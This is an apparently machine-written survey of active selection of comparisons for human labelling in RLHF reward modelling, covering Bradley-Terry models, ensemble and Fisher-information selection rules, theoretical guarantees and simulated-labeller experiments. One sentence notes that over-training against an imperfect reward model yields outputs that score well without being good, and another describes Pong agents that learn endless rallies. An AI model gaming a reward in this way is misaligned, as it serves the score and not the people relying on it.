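# Active selection of examples for human labelling in reward modelling

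## How reward models learn from human comparisons, and how examples are chosen for labelling

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare outputs and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Much of the early work concerned simulated robots and video games, where a goal such as a clean backflip is easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it as one of three parts of current post-training, which turns a model trained on internet text into a usable assistant. The other two are fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning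 on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Human judgements are the expensive part of training a reward model. In active selection, developers try to reduce the number needed by using the current model to decide which unlabelled examples are worth a person's time, instead of drawing examples at random. How much this saves seems to depend heavily on who or what gives the labels. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many studies test new methods with simulated feedback, in which a program stands in for the person.

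### From comparisons to a reward model

OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), is the standard example for language models. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. For about 33,000 prompts, the team then asked a contractor to rank between four and nine responses sampled from its models. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36. The team fitted a reward model to these comparisons.

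The last step needed no new human labels. The language model generated responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting point, because too much training against an imperfect reward model leads to outputs that score well but aren't good. In the final evaluation, labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

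Nobody tells the reward model what score a response deserves. It has to infer scores from choices, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

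If the two scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning.

Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For one comparison, with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

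$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If a reward model scores response A one point above response B, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller picks A and 1.31 when the labeller picks B. Training changes the score gap in proportion to the probability the model gave to the response that wasn't picked, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The main motivation for active selection is that a comparison whose outcome the model already predicts correctly with 99% probability barely changes the scores but still takes a person's time to label.

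The formula uses only differences in score, so adding ten points to every response's score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. The overlap between comparisons from the same prompt matters more for labelling budgets. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, and the team had to process each prompt's comparisons as one unit. Thirty-six comparisons from one ranking are therefore much less useful than thirty-six from separate prompts, and a raw count of comparisons can overstate how much information a dataset contains.

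*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of that name (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each response's score with a multiple of the log of a ratio. The ratio is the probability that the model in training assigns to the response, divided by the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to it.

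### The active selection loop

In basic RLHF, developers choose examples for labelling at random from their models' outputs. This is the baseline that any selection method has to beat with the same number of labels. Active selection instead works in a loop, using the labels collected so far to choose the next examples.

1. Developers gather a pool of unlabelled examples, usually prompts with two or more responses each.
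2. A selection rule, also called an acquisition function, gives every example in the pool a number for how useful its label should be.
3. The examples with the highest numbers form a batch.
4. Labellers judge the batch, and their answers join the training data.
5. Developers retrain the reward model on everything labelled so far, recompute the numbers, and go round again.

In the third step, a rule that scores each example on its own can fill a batch with near-copies of one puzzling case, even though a single label would have been enough for all of them. Choosing a batch whose examples complement each other is much harder to compute, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that most methods instead generate candidates at random and pick the best ones individually.

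In online training, where labels arrive while the language model is still learning, the pool of examples to choose from also changes. Each update changes the model's outputs, so comparisons that were informative earlier may involve responses the model no longer writes.

Such a loop involves three choices. One is which prompts to use: a reward model trained on thousands of summaries and a few legal questions would probably improve more with additional legal questions. Another is which pair of responses to compare. Comparing two nearly identical answers to a prompt reveals little, and so does comparing a good answer with gibberish, because the outcome is predictable.

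The remaining choice is the labeller. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe the common way of bringing people's reliability into the formula, which is to multiply the score gap by a number $\beta$ for each labeller:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, \beta) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big).$$

With a score gap of 1, a labeller whose $\beta$ is 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one whose $\beta$ is 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. The selection method can then choose both which comparison to label and who should label it. But a single $\beta$ per person is crude because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. The formula also assumes that all labellers share the same underlying preferences, so a careful labeller with different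 preferences gets a low $\beta$, as a careless one would.

### Model uncertainty and label noise

A prediction of 50% can mean two different things. Suppose three reward models, trained on slightly different samples of the same labels, predict the chance that a labeller will prefer the first of two answers to a tax question. Their predictions are 90%, 50% and 10%. The average is 50%, but the models disagree because the training data include few tax questions, and a few more labels on such questions would bring their predictions closer together. This is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty.

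*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents a pair of news summaries from an existing dataset for which eleven annotators chose one summary and eleven chose the other. Three well-trained reward models might all correctly predict a 50% chance of either being chosen, and more labels would only confirm the split. This variation in the answers is called label noise. It can come from taste, carelessness or an even match, and it remains however much the model learns.

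A rule that selects comparisons with predictions near 50% can't distinguish the two cases. Kaufmann and colleagues criticise one popular rule on this ground. It measures the randomness expected in people's answers, so it steers labellers toward the hardest comparisons to answer. An ensemble, meaning several reward models or several output heads on one model, can distinguish them because its predictions vary widely for the tax question and not at all for the summaries.

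Label noise in this field is large. The contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers compared summaries themselves. They agreed on about 65% of the most difficult comparisons, about 80% of the easiest, and about 95% of those they had discussed with each other. Discussion can therefore remove some of the noise that looks irreducible, but collecting more quick labels would not.

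Noisy labels can still be useful. In the same summarisation project, low-confidence labels helped the reward model less than confident ones did, but keeping them was better than dropping them. That finding concerns labels already collected, so it doesn't settle whether to seek out such comparisons. Noise can also carry information. If people choose A over B nine times in ten, the split indicates how large the gap between A and B is, whereas a perfectly consistent labeller would reveal only their order.

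### What "efficient" can refer to

Papers on active selection usually count labels. The people who pay for labelling also care about other quantities, and one can rise while another falls.

Lambert puts the price of a single human preference label, as of 2026, at a dollar or more and sometimes above ten dollars, against less than a cent for an AI label, which makes pipelines that use both attractive. The price of a human label also depends on the example. If a selection rule cuts the number of comparisons by a third but picks ones that take 50% longer to judge, the total labour cost is unchanged.

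Expert time is a separate constraint, because buyers can't always get it promptly even when they can pay. According to Lambert, they have to reserve labels in mathematics and coding weeks ahead.

Delay also limits how examples can be chosen. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about 500,000 dollars, in which the supplier delivers labels weekly over six weeks and the buyer expects to discard a good part of the early batches. Under such terms, a selection loop that retrains between deliveries can run perhaps five or six times. When a person is waiting at a screen for the next comparison, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it may be better to show a fairly good one immediately than to compute the best one.

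Active selection requires extra computing, because someone has to generate more examples than the labellers will see, score all of them, and often train several reward models instead of one.

### Christiano et al. (2017) and the first ablation

Active selection has been part of modern RLHF from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without giving them access to the score. A labeller watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one in which better things happened. Most of the labellers were contractors who were given a brief description of the task. A typical comparison took them three to five seconds, and a whole run took between half an hour and five hours of their time.

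The reward model scored each moment of a clip, and the totals for the two clips went into the Bradley-Terry formula. The team made one change to the formula, assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which caps any predicted preference at 95%. Without such a cap, the formula gives a mistake on an obvious comparison a probability close to zero, but people do sometimes press the wrong key on these comparisons.

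To choose the comparisons, the team trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the labels collected so far. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they planned to show the labeller. Each model predicted which clip the labeller would prefer, and the team selected the pairs with the highest variance in these predictions. This rule targets model uncertainty, so it skips pairs for which all three models agree that either clip is equally likely to be preferred. The uncertainty estimate is rough with only three models, and Christiano and colleagues call it "a crude approximation".

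They also tested selection by variance with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system to see what it contributes. They kept the ensemble for predicting reward but chose the comparisons at random. The results varied by task, and they concluded that in some tasks selection by variance "actually impairs performance". They report learning curves for each task but no overall figure for labels saved.

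All the labels in that ablation came from a simulated labeller, a program that read the task's true score and always preferred the clip that had earned more. Each run used 700 labels in robotics and about 5,500 in Atari, and the results were averaged over five runs and three runs respectively. Human contractors supplied labels elsewhere in the paper, in single runs of the full method. On the robotics tasks, their labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, apart from one task where they did better. On the Atari games, they often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suspect that labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of work made the human labels less efficient. The ablation therefore leaves open whether choosing examples by variance helps or hurts when people label them, and its results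 were mixed even with an error-free labeller.

The result was clearer in another ablation with simulated labels, where agents went badly wrong when all the labels came at the beginning of training. On Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The timing of the labels mattered a great deal in this experiment, which is a disadvantage for any method that selects from a fixed pool gathered beforehand.

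The paper also reports that the reward model learned more per clip but less per frame from longer clips, so their efficiency depended on which unit was used. The team chose to save human time, and used the shortest clips for which viewers no longer spent most of their effort working out what was going on. They estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game would take about five hours, or 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with 25 dollars for computing, and concluded that further savings in labels were already bringing diminishing returns. That is less than a cent per label. At the prices Lambert gives for comparing language model responses, which take far longer to read than a two-second clip takes to watch, a label costs more than a hundred times as much, so the case for saving labels is stronger.

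Several of the same researchers dropped the rule a year later, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). They trained agents on nine games from a mixture of expert play and comparisons, with most comparisons again coming from a simulated labeller. They write that they would ideally have selected clips by uncertainty, but the ensemble method "did not improve on uniform sampling" and slowed down the reward model's updates, so they chose clips at random.

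One possible reason is that disagreement within an ensemble measures how unsure the reward model is, but not whether resolving that uncertainty would change the agent's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues had already said they would prefer to choose comparisons by their expected value of information, but left this to future work. This criterion rates a comparison by how much its answer should improve later decisions, averaged over the answers the labeller might give.

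## What statistical theory says about informative comparisons

Fisher information is a standard measure of how much an observation improves the precision of a model's estimated parameters. It underlies optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics for choosing which measurements to make. For a reward model with a simple form, developers can estimate the Fisher information of a comparison before anyone labels it.

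### The Fisher information of one comparison

In its simple, linear form, a reward model represents each response by a list of $d$ numbers, called its features and written $\phi(x,y)$, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. For a language model, the features are typically the inputs to the network's final layer, and $\theta$ is that layer's weights. If $z=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$ is the difference in features between two responses, the Bradley-Terry probability that a labeller prefers the first is $p=\sigma(\theta^\top z)$, so fitting the reward model is ordinary logistic regression.

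Let $h$ be 1 if the labeller picks the first response and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of that answer is

$$\ell(\theta)=h\log p+(1-h)\log(1-p).$$

Its gradient with respect to the weights is $(h-p)z$. Differentiating again removes $h$, so the result doesn't depend on which response the labeller picks:

$$-\nabla^2\ell(\theta)=p(1-p)\,zz^\top.$$

This matrix is the Fisher information of the comparison. The outer product $zz^\top$ has the entry $z_iz_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and shows which features differ between the two responses and by how much. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the labeller's answer, which peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 50%. Information from separate comparisons adds up, and with many labels the inverse of the total approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses this formula to select comparisons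 for reward models.

When one factor is large, the other is often small, because responses that differ a lot tend to have a predictable winner. With a single feature and a true weight of 1, the difference $z$ equals the gap in reward, and the information is $z^2p(1-p)$.

| Gap $z$ | Chance of picking the better response | $p(1-p)$ | Information | Labels that equal one label at a gap of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
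| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.01 | 44 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 | 2.2 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.09 | 5 |

Information peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. After 100 labels, the standard error of the weight is about 0.15 at this gap, compared with about 1.0 at a gap of 0.2, which is as large as the weight. A rule that selects comparisons with predictions near 50% would choose the least informative of these four.

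It doesn't follow that near-ties are always poor value. Suppose there are two features, accuracy and politeness, each with a weight of 1, and one response is two points more accurate and two points less polite than the other. The rewards are equal, so $p$ is 50%, but the information matrix is

$$0.25\begin{pmatrix}4&-4\\-4&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The label gives a good deal of information about which feature matters more to the labeller, but none about the sum of the two weights. Labelling a near-tie is wasteful when the responses have similar features. With only one feature, responses with nearly equal rewards always have nearly equal feature values, so the table can't separate the effect of close rewards from the effect of similar features.

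The formula also depends on unknown weights, so developers have to use their current estimate, and a bad estimate leads to bad choices. If the true weight is 1 and the current estimate is 3, the best gap appears to be $z=0.8$, where the true information is 0.14, about a third of the maximum. This is one reason to collect labels in rounds. The calculation also assumes that labellers err exactly as the Bradley-Terry curve predicts. If they sometimes answer at random, the largest gaps lose the most value.

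### What each selection rule favours

The next table applies four common selection rules to five imaginary comparisons. For each comparison, an ensemble of three reward models has predicted the chance that a labeller prefers the first response. The top two rows are the tax question and the evenly split news summaries described earlier.

| Three predictions | Predictive entropy (bits) | Ensemble variance | Expected information gain (bits) | Predicted gap |
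|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 1.00 | 0.107 | 0.354 | 0 |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 46%, 50%, 54% | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 91%, 95%, 99% | 0.29 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 3.3 |
| 99%, 99%, 99% | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |

Predictive entropy is $H(\bar p)=-\bar p\log_2\bar p-(1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average prediction. It reaches its maximum of one bit at 50%, so the tax question and the summaries get the same score. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same term for a measure of the language model's own answers to a prompt. The method samples several answers and averages the negative log of their probabilities. A high value means that the model spreads its probability over many different answers. The method uses this score to pick prompts, without predicting what a labeller would prefer.

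Ensemble variance, the rule that Christiano and colleagues used, gives the evenly split summaries a score of zero.

Expected information gain also targets disagreement, but on a firmer footing. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, start from a natural aim, which is to choose the example whose label should most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computing this directly is expensive, because it means updating the model for every example and every possible answer. They point out that the expected reduction equals the mutual information between the label and the parameters, and that mutual information is symmetric. One can therefore calculate it from predictions alone:

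$$\text{gain}=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the prediction of model $k$ out of $K$. For the tax question, the entropy of the average is 1 bit and the average of the entropies is 0.65, which leaves 0.35. The gain is high when the models are individually confident and contradict each other, hence the name Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. Variance and gain mostly agree, but not near certainty. The third and fourth rows have the same variance, yet the gain is about six times larger in the fourth. Near the extremes, a small difference in probability corresponds to a large difference in reward.

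BALD has known weaknesses. It measures information about all the parameters, including those that hardly affect the predictions anyone needs. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues for measuring information about predictions on the inputs that matter instead. BALD is also designed to choose one example at a time. According to *BatchBALD* (2019), people usually apply it to batches by taking the examples with the highest individual scores, which amounts to scoring a batch by the sum of its examples' scores. This leads to the problem of near-copies described earlier, which BatchBALD avoids by scoring the batch as a whole. Finally, the score is only as good as the spread of models used to compute it. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) describes approximate Bayesian inference in large models as inherently biased, and adds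 a second term to the score that rewards prompts from thinly covered regions of the feature space.

D-optimal design uses the Fisher information matrix instead of an ensemble. It chooses the batch that maximises the determinant of the total information matrix, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. Suppose earlier labels have given 10 units of information about one feature and 1 unit about another, so that the determinant is 10. One more unit about the first feature would raise it to 11, while one more about the second would raise it to 20. D-optimal design therefore favours large feature differences in unexplored directions, with outcomes that aren't too predictable. Shen and colleagues note that it has the same objective as BALD if uncertainty about the weights follows a bell curve.

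Finding the exact best batch is infeasible, since there are more than $10^{135}$ ways to choose 50 comparisons from 10,000. Shen and colleagues instead start from the whole pool and rank each comparison by how fast the determinant changes with that comparison's weight. This again scores comparisons individually, although a comparison with many near-copies in the pool gets a lower score than it would without them. A variant of D-optimal design leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$. It needs no reward model, so developers can choose every comparison before collecting any labels, but it can't avoid pairs with an obvious winner.

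The largest-gap rule picks the pairs with the greatest predicted difference in reward, the opposite of what predictive entropy picks. This looks like a mistake on the Fisher calculation, since a gap of 6 carries a fifth of the information of a gap of 2.4. Shen and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that it suits a search for high-reward responses better than it suits accurate prediction of every comparison.

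Double Thompson sampling is a search of this kind. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) introduced it for a fixed list of options that users compare two at a time. The algorithm records wins and losses for every pair of options and turns each record into a probability distribution over the true win rate. Each round has four steps.

1. Drop the options whose records make them unlikely to beat the most rivals.
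2. Draw a plausible win rate for every pair from its distribution, and pick the remaining option that wins the most match-ups under these draws.
3. Draw new win rates against that option, and pick the strongest opponent among those that haven't already clearly beaten it.
4. Ask the user to compare the two, and update the record.

An option with few comparisons has a wide distribution, so its sampled win rate is sometimes high enough for it to be chosen. As evidence builds up, both draws settle on the best option, and the algorithm ends up comparing it with itself. Such a comparison reveals nothing, but Wu and Liu aim to show users good options, and by then the algorithm has found one. A language model has far too many possible responses to record their wins in a table. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) instead uses a neural network that estimates its own uncertainty, and samples both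 responses according to their probability of being the best. The paper contrasts this with a rule called infomax, which picks the pair whose label should reveal the most. Double Thompson sampling uses few labels to distinguish between poor answers, which is sensible if the language model will never write them, but less so if the reward model will later have to score them.

### Putting every pair in the right order

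Most of these rules reduce uncertainty about the reward, regardless of how much certainty a particular use requires. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, pursue the narrower aim of correctly predicting which response is better in every pair in the pool. This requires only the sign of the difference in reward between the two responses, not its size.

For each pair, the labels so far give an estimate of the gap, $\hat\theta^\top z$, and a confidence interval around it. The half-width $w(z)$ of the interval is proportional to $\sqrt{z^\top I^{-1}z}$, where $I$ is the total Fisher information. Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 2.0, give or take 1.5, and another has an estimated gap of 0.1, give or take 0.4. The first interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 and the second from −0.3 to 0.5. A rule that shrinks the widest interval would ask about the first pair.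 But its interval lies entirely above zero, so the order is already settled, and Zhao and Jun would ask about the second. Their simple version of the method scores each pair by its remaining uncertainty,

$$w(z)-|\hat\theta^\top z|,$$

which is how far the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. The score is 0.3 for the second pair and −0.5 for the first.

They work out how much this can save in an extreme case. There are $d$ pairs, each with its own feature, so a label on one pair reveals nothing about the others. All the true gaps are 1 except one, which is a small number $\varepsilon$. The number of labels needed to determine the sign of a gap is proportional to one over the gap squared. A rule based on interval width alone labels all the pairs about equally often until it has determined the sign of the smallest gap, which takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels in total.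 Scoring by remaining uncertainty drops each pair once its sign is determined, so it takes on the order of $d+1/\varepsilon^2$ labels. With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The example favours the method, because real comparisons share features. In the one-feature case above, the sign of every gap depends on the sign of a single weight, so the fastest way to settle a pair with a gap of 0.2 is to label a pair with a gap of 2.4. Zhao and Jun's more elaborate algorithm can use this. In each round it calculates which mix of comparisons, from anywhere in the pool, would most quickly shrink the intervals of the pairs still unsettled. They also prove a lower bound on the number of labels that any reliable method needs. The leading term of their guarantee is within a constant factor of that bound, and the factor grows with the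 largest true gap in the pool. By their formula it is about 1.2 when the largest gap is 2 and about 19 when it is 5, before logarithms and a further fixed constant.

The elaborate algorithm's last step is expensive because it collects new labels for every comparison selected in the main rounds. It then fits the final reward model to those new labels alone. This step is needed because the confidence interval is valid only if the choice of comparisons didn't depend on earlier labels, and in an adaptive method it does. The simple version skips this step and uses a confidence interval whose proof doesn't cover adaptive selection.

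Whether this aim is right depends on how the reward model will be used. In the example with 100 pairs, about half of the 200 labels go to a single pair where labellers prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time. If a language model gives the worse response, the loss is 0.1 points of reward. A developer who cared only about the average reward of the final outputs would stop collecting labels for that pair much sooner. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all the responses, because one that correctly identifies the best of three can still rank the other two in the wrong order. They leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

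### Guarantees and what their symbols mean

Any active method has to beat random selection. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that random selection can fail badly. They construct a pool of $N$ prompts with two responses each, and developers can label only $T$ of the prompts, far fewer than $N$. Each response has two features, and $z$ is the first response's features minus the second's. On all the prompts but one, the responses differ only in the first feature, with $z=(1,0)$. On the one rare prompt, $z=(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the first response is better by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt.

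Random selection will probably miss the rare prompt, and if $\alpha$ is large, every labeller will probably pick the better response. If both happen, the fitted model puts all its weight on the first feature. It is right about the common prompts, but on the rare one it predicts a gap of $-\alpha/2$ and prefers the wrong response. Das and colleagues set $\alpha=2\log(N-1)$, so this happens with probability at least $1-2T/N$. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, random selection fails at least 98% of the time, and the model then predicts a gap of $-9.2$ on the rare prompt when the true gap is $9.2$.

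Failure here is measured by the worst prompt in the pool. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is less than a thousandth of a point. The result is therefore a warning about rare prompts and matters most where a single mistake is serious. It also requires the rare prompt to look unusual before anyone labels it, so that a selection rule can find it.

Their own method, Active Preference Optimization, chooses the prompt and pair with the widest interval. In the example it would reach the rare prompt by its second label, because a label on a common prompt leaves the second feature unexplored. For the general case, they prove that the loss on the worst prompt is at most on the order of

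$$d\sqrt{\kappa/T},$$

leaving out logarithms and factors for the size of the weights. Here $d$ is the number of features and $T$ the number of labels, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. The symbol $\kappa$ stands for the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$, and measures how predictable the most lopsided comparison can be. It is about 10 if the largest possible gap is 2, about 150 if the gap is 5, and about 22,000 if it is 10. In their counterexample $\kappa$ is at least about $N$. With far fewer than $N$ labels, the bound is then larger than the very error that random selection makes, so the method's success there comes from the geometry of the example and not from the guarantee.

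Active Preference Optimization refits the model after every answer. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) consider this unrealistic with human labellers. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, they use optimal design to choose all the comparisons in advance. They assume that the weights and features have length at most 1, which keeps $\kappa$ small. The loss on the worst prompt is then at most on the order of $d/\sqrt T$, and they prove that no method can improve on this order in the worst case. This is encouraging for a buyer who receives labels in a few large deliveries, because a fixed plan already achieves the best possible worst-case rate.

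The two bounds agree only loosely. The constant is 30 in the upper bound and about 0.0017 in the lower, a ratio of roughly 18,000, and the number of labels depends on the square of that ratio. The bounds describe how error falls as labels accumulate, but they can't be used to set a labelling budget. They also don't imply that random selection is much worse than active selection. If the feature differences in a pool are already spread evenly in all directions, a random sample is close to an optimal design, so active selection would save few labels.

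The result also requires a fixed pool. Scheid and colleagues show that if prompts and responses arrive one set at a time, and an adversary can choose them, no method is guaranteed to reduce the error to zero. The pool also changes in online training, though not adversarially, so a guarantee for a fixed pool doesn't necessarily apply.

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, limit the number of questions in a different way. Prompts arrive one by one, and the algorithm proposes two responses to each. If the interval for the gap between them is wider than a threshold $\Gamma$, it asks a labeller, and otherwise it moves on. Each question narrows the intervals, so only a limited number of pairs can ever exceed the threshold, on the order of $d/\Gamma^2$. To avoid lasting mistakes, the threshold has to be about $\Delta/\sqrt d$, where $\Delta$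 is the smallest non-zero difference in reward between the best response to a prompt and any other response to it. Substituting this gives their bound on the number of labels:

$$\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

The bound leaves out logarithmic factors in other quantities, but it doesn't grow with the number of prompts, so after enough questions the algorithm can handle any number of further prompts without asking again. However, $\Delta$ is a minimum over every prompt, so a single prompt with two almost equally good answers can make the bound much larger. With 10 features, the expression is 100 if $\Delta$ is 1, and 10,000 if $\Delta$ is 0.1. Scheid and colleagues avoid this kind of quantity because the gap between two language model responses can be arbitrarily close to zero. The number of features matters as much. With 2,000 features, a modest number for the last layer of a language model, the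 expression is 4 million even if $\Delta$ is 1.

Ji and colleagues' algorithm also requires developers to know $\Delta$ in advance or try several values. For their language model experiments, they built a different method. It measures uncertainty by how close the predicted gap is to zero, so it can't separate label noise from model uncertainty. They state that their theory doesn't directly apply to this method.

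### Testing the assumptions

All these guarantees except those of Wu and Liu require a reward that is linear in known features. This is roughly true by construction when developers freeze a language model and train only a final layer on top of it, provided the frozen features capture what people care about. When training changes the whole network, the features change too, and a comparison chosen because it was informative under the old features may be no more informative than most under the new ones. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) extends guarantees on the number of human comparisons to rewards given by a two-layer neural network. The extension assumes that the true reward belongs to a particular family of such networks, and that comparisons with a fixed baseline policy are informative enough in every direction. Both assumptions are hard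 to check for a language model.

A linear model that is wrong does more damage under active selection than under random selection. Suppose labellers prefer longer answers up to 500 words and shorter ones beyond that, and that most answers in the pool are under 500 words. A model trained on random comparisons mostly learns that longer is better, which is right for most of the pool. D-optimal design without the factor $p(1-p)$ selects the pairs that differ most in length, so it pairs answers of 50 words with answers of 950. If labellers find these equally bad, their choices split evenly, and the model learns with great confidence that length doesn't matter. More labels of the same kind won't correct this error. A partly random sample protects against it, but is somewhat less efficient if the linear model was right.

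The calculations also assume that every label is an independent draw. In the example with a smallest gap of 0.1, Zhao and Jun's rule needs about 100 labels for a single pair. One person who answers the same question 100 times will mostly repeat the first answer, so the labels have to come from many people. An existing dataset with one recorded answer per pair can't supply them. The overlapping comparisons from a single ranking, as in InstructGPT, are not independent either.

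Finally, the theory assumes one stable labeller, or a crowd that behaves like one. Wu and Liu explicitly assume that preferences stay the same over time and that the order in which the options appear has no effect. Suppose half the labellers like formal answers and half dislike them just as strongly. Their answers average out to 50%, so the fitted weight on formality approaches zero and its interval keeps narrowing, although a weight of zero describes none of them. Zhao and Jun assume that there are no exact ties. Without that assumption, the interval for the pair of summaries on which annotators split eleven to eleven might never exclude zero, and their rule could keep sending that pair to labellers long after it had settled all the others.

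## Simulated tests of selection rules for training a reward model

To compare selection rules, researchers have to train a separate reward model for each rule, and they usually repeat every run several times. Shen and colleagues tested eight methods with three language models, two datasets and five random seeds, which makes 240 runs for each batch size. At $1 per label, 10,000 human labels for each of these 240 runs would have cost $2.4 million. They used existing reward models as labellers instead of people.

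Simulation also makes the rules easier to compare. The labeller applies the same standard to the examples each rule selects. Researchers can label the whole pool in advance, rerun the selection as often as they like, and check the trained reward model against the exact preferences it was meant to learn.

### What a simulated labeller leaves out

A simulated labeller doesn't get tired, misread the prompt or skim a long answer, and it takes no longer over a close comparison than over an easy one. Whether it always gives the same label to the same comparison depends on its design. The simulator in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* is a reward model that converts its scores into Bradley-Terry probabilities and samples each label from them. Two labels for the same comparison agree only about 62% of the time, as would be expected if people split roughly 75 to 25 on a typical comparison. This noise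 follows exactly the formula that the trained reward model assumes, but human mistakes may not follow it.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Qwen 3 235B, as a judge. The judge scores each response separately for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and prefers the response with the higher average. It always gives the same pair the same label, so there is no random disagreement. On a separate benchmark, it agreed with human annotators 62.7% of the time. The team said they aimed to compare selection rules on a large scale, not to replace human judgement.

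In some experiments, the simulated labeller also scores the results. A high score then means that the reward model has learned to imitate that labeller, whose preferences only partly match people's. The simulated labeller in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* predicted about 75% of the human choices in held-out test data. Zhao and Jun reduce the dependence on any one judge by using two other reward models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, to score the responses their reward model picks.

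### Ranking responses from a single language model

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* describes itself as the first work to show a substantial benefit from active selection in tuning language models. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt, and a selection rule picked two for the simulator to compare. The trained reward model then chose the best of 100 new responses to each of 2,048 test prompts. Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 labels to reach the quality that random pairs reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first and then fell far behind. The paper suggests that infomax kept seeking information about responses even when that did not help to find the best ones.

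Shen and colleagues tested the reward model more broadly, having it rank 500 responses to each test prompt and checking the quality of the response it ranked first. In each round they drew 500 prompts, formed 22,500 candidate pairs from ten responses to each prompt, and sent between 125 and 1,000 pairs for labelling. The reward model was a small network on top of frozen language model features, and D-optimal selection used the features in the network's last layer.

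D-optimal selection did best and gave the steadiest results, whether or not it took earlier labels into account. The paper includes learning curves but no overall figure for how many labels were saved. In a two-dimensional toy problem, D-optimal selection spread its pairs widely and often compared several points with the same anchor.

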